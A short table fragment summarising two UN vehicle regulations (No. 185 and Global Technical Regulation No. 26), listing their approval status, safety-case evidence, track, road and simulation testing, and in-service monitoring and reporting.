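| UN Regulation No. 185 | Objection period until the end of January 2027 | Evidence for the claims in the safety case | Track, road and simulation tests | Monitoring and reporting |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Approved; needs national law | As for No. 185 | As for No. 185 | As for No. 185 |
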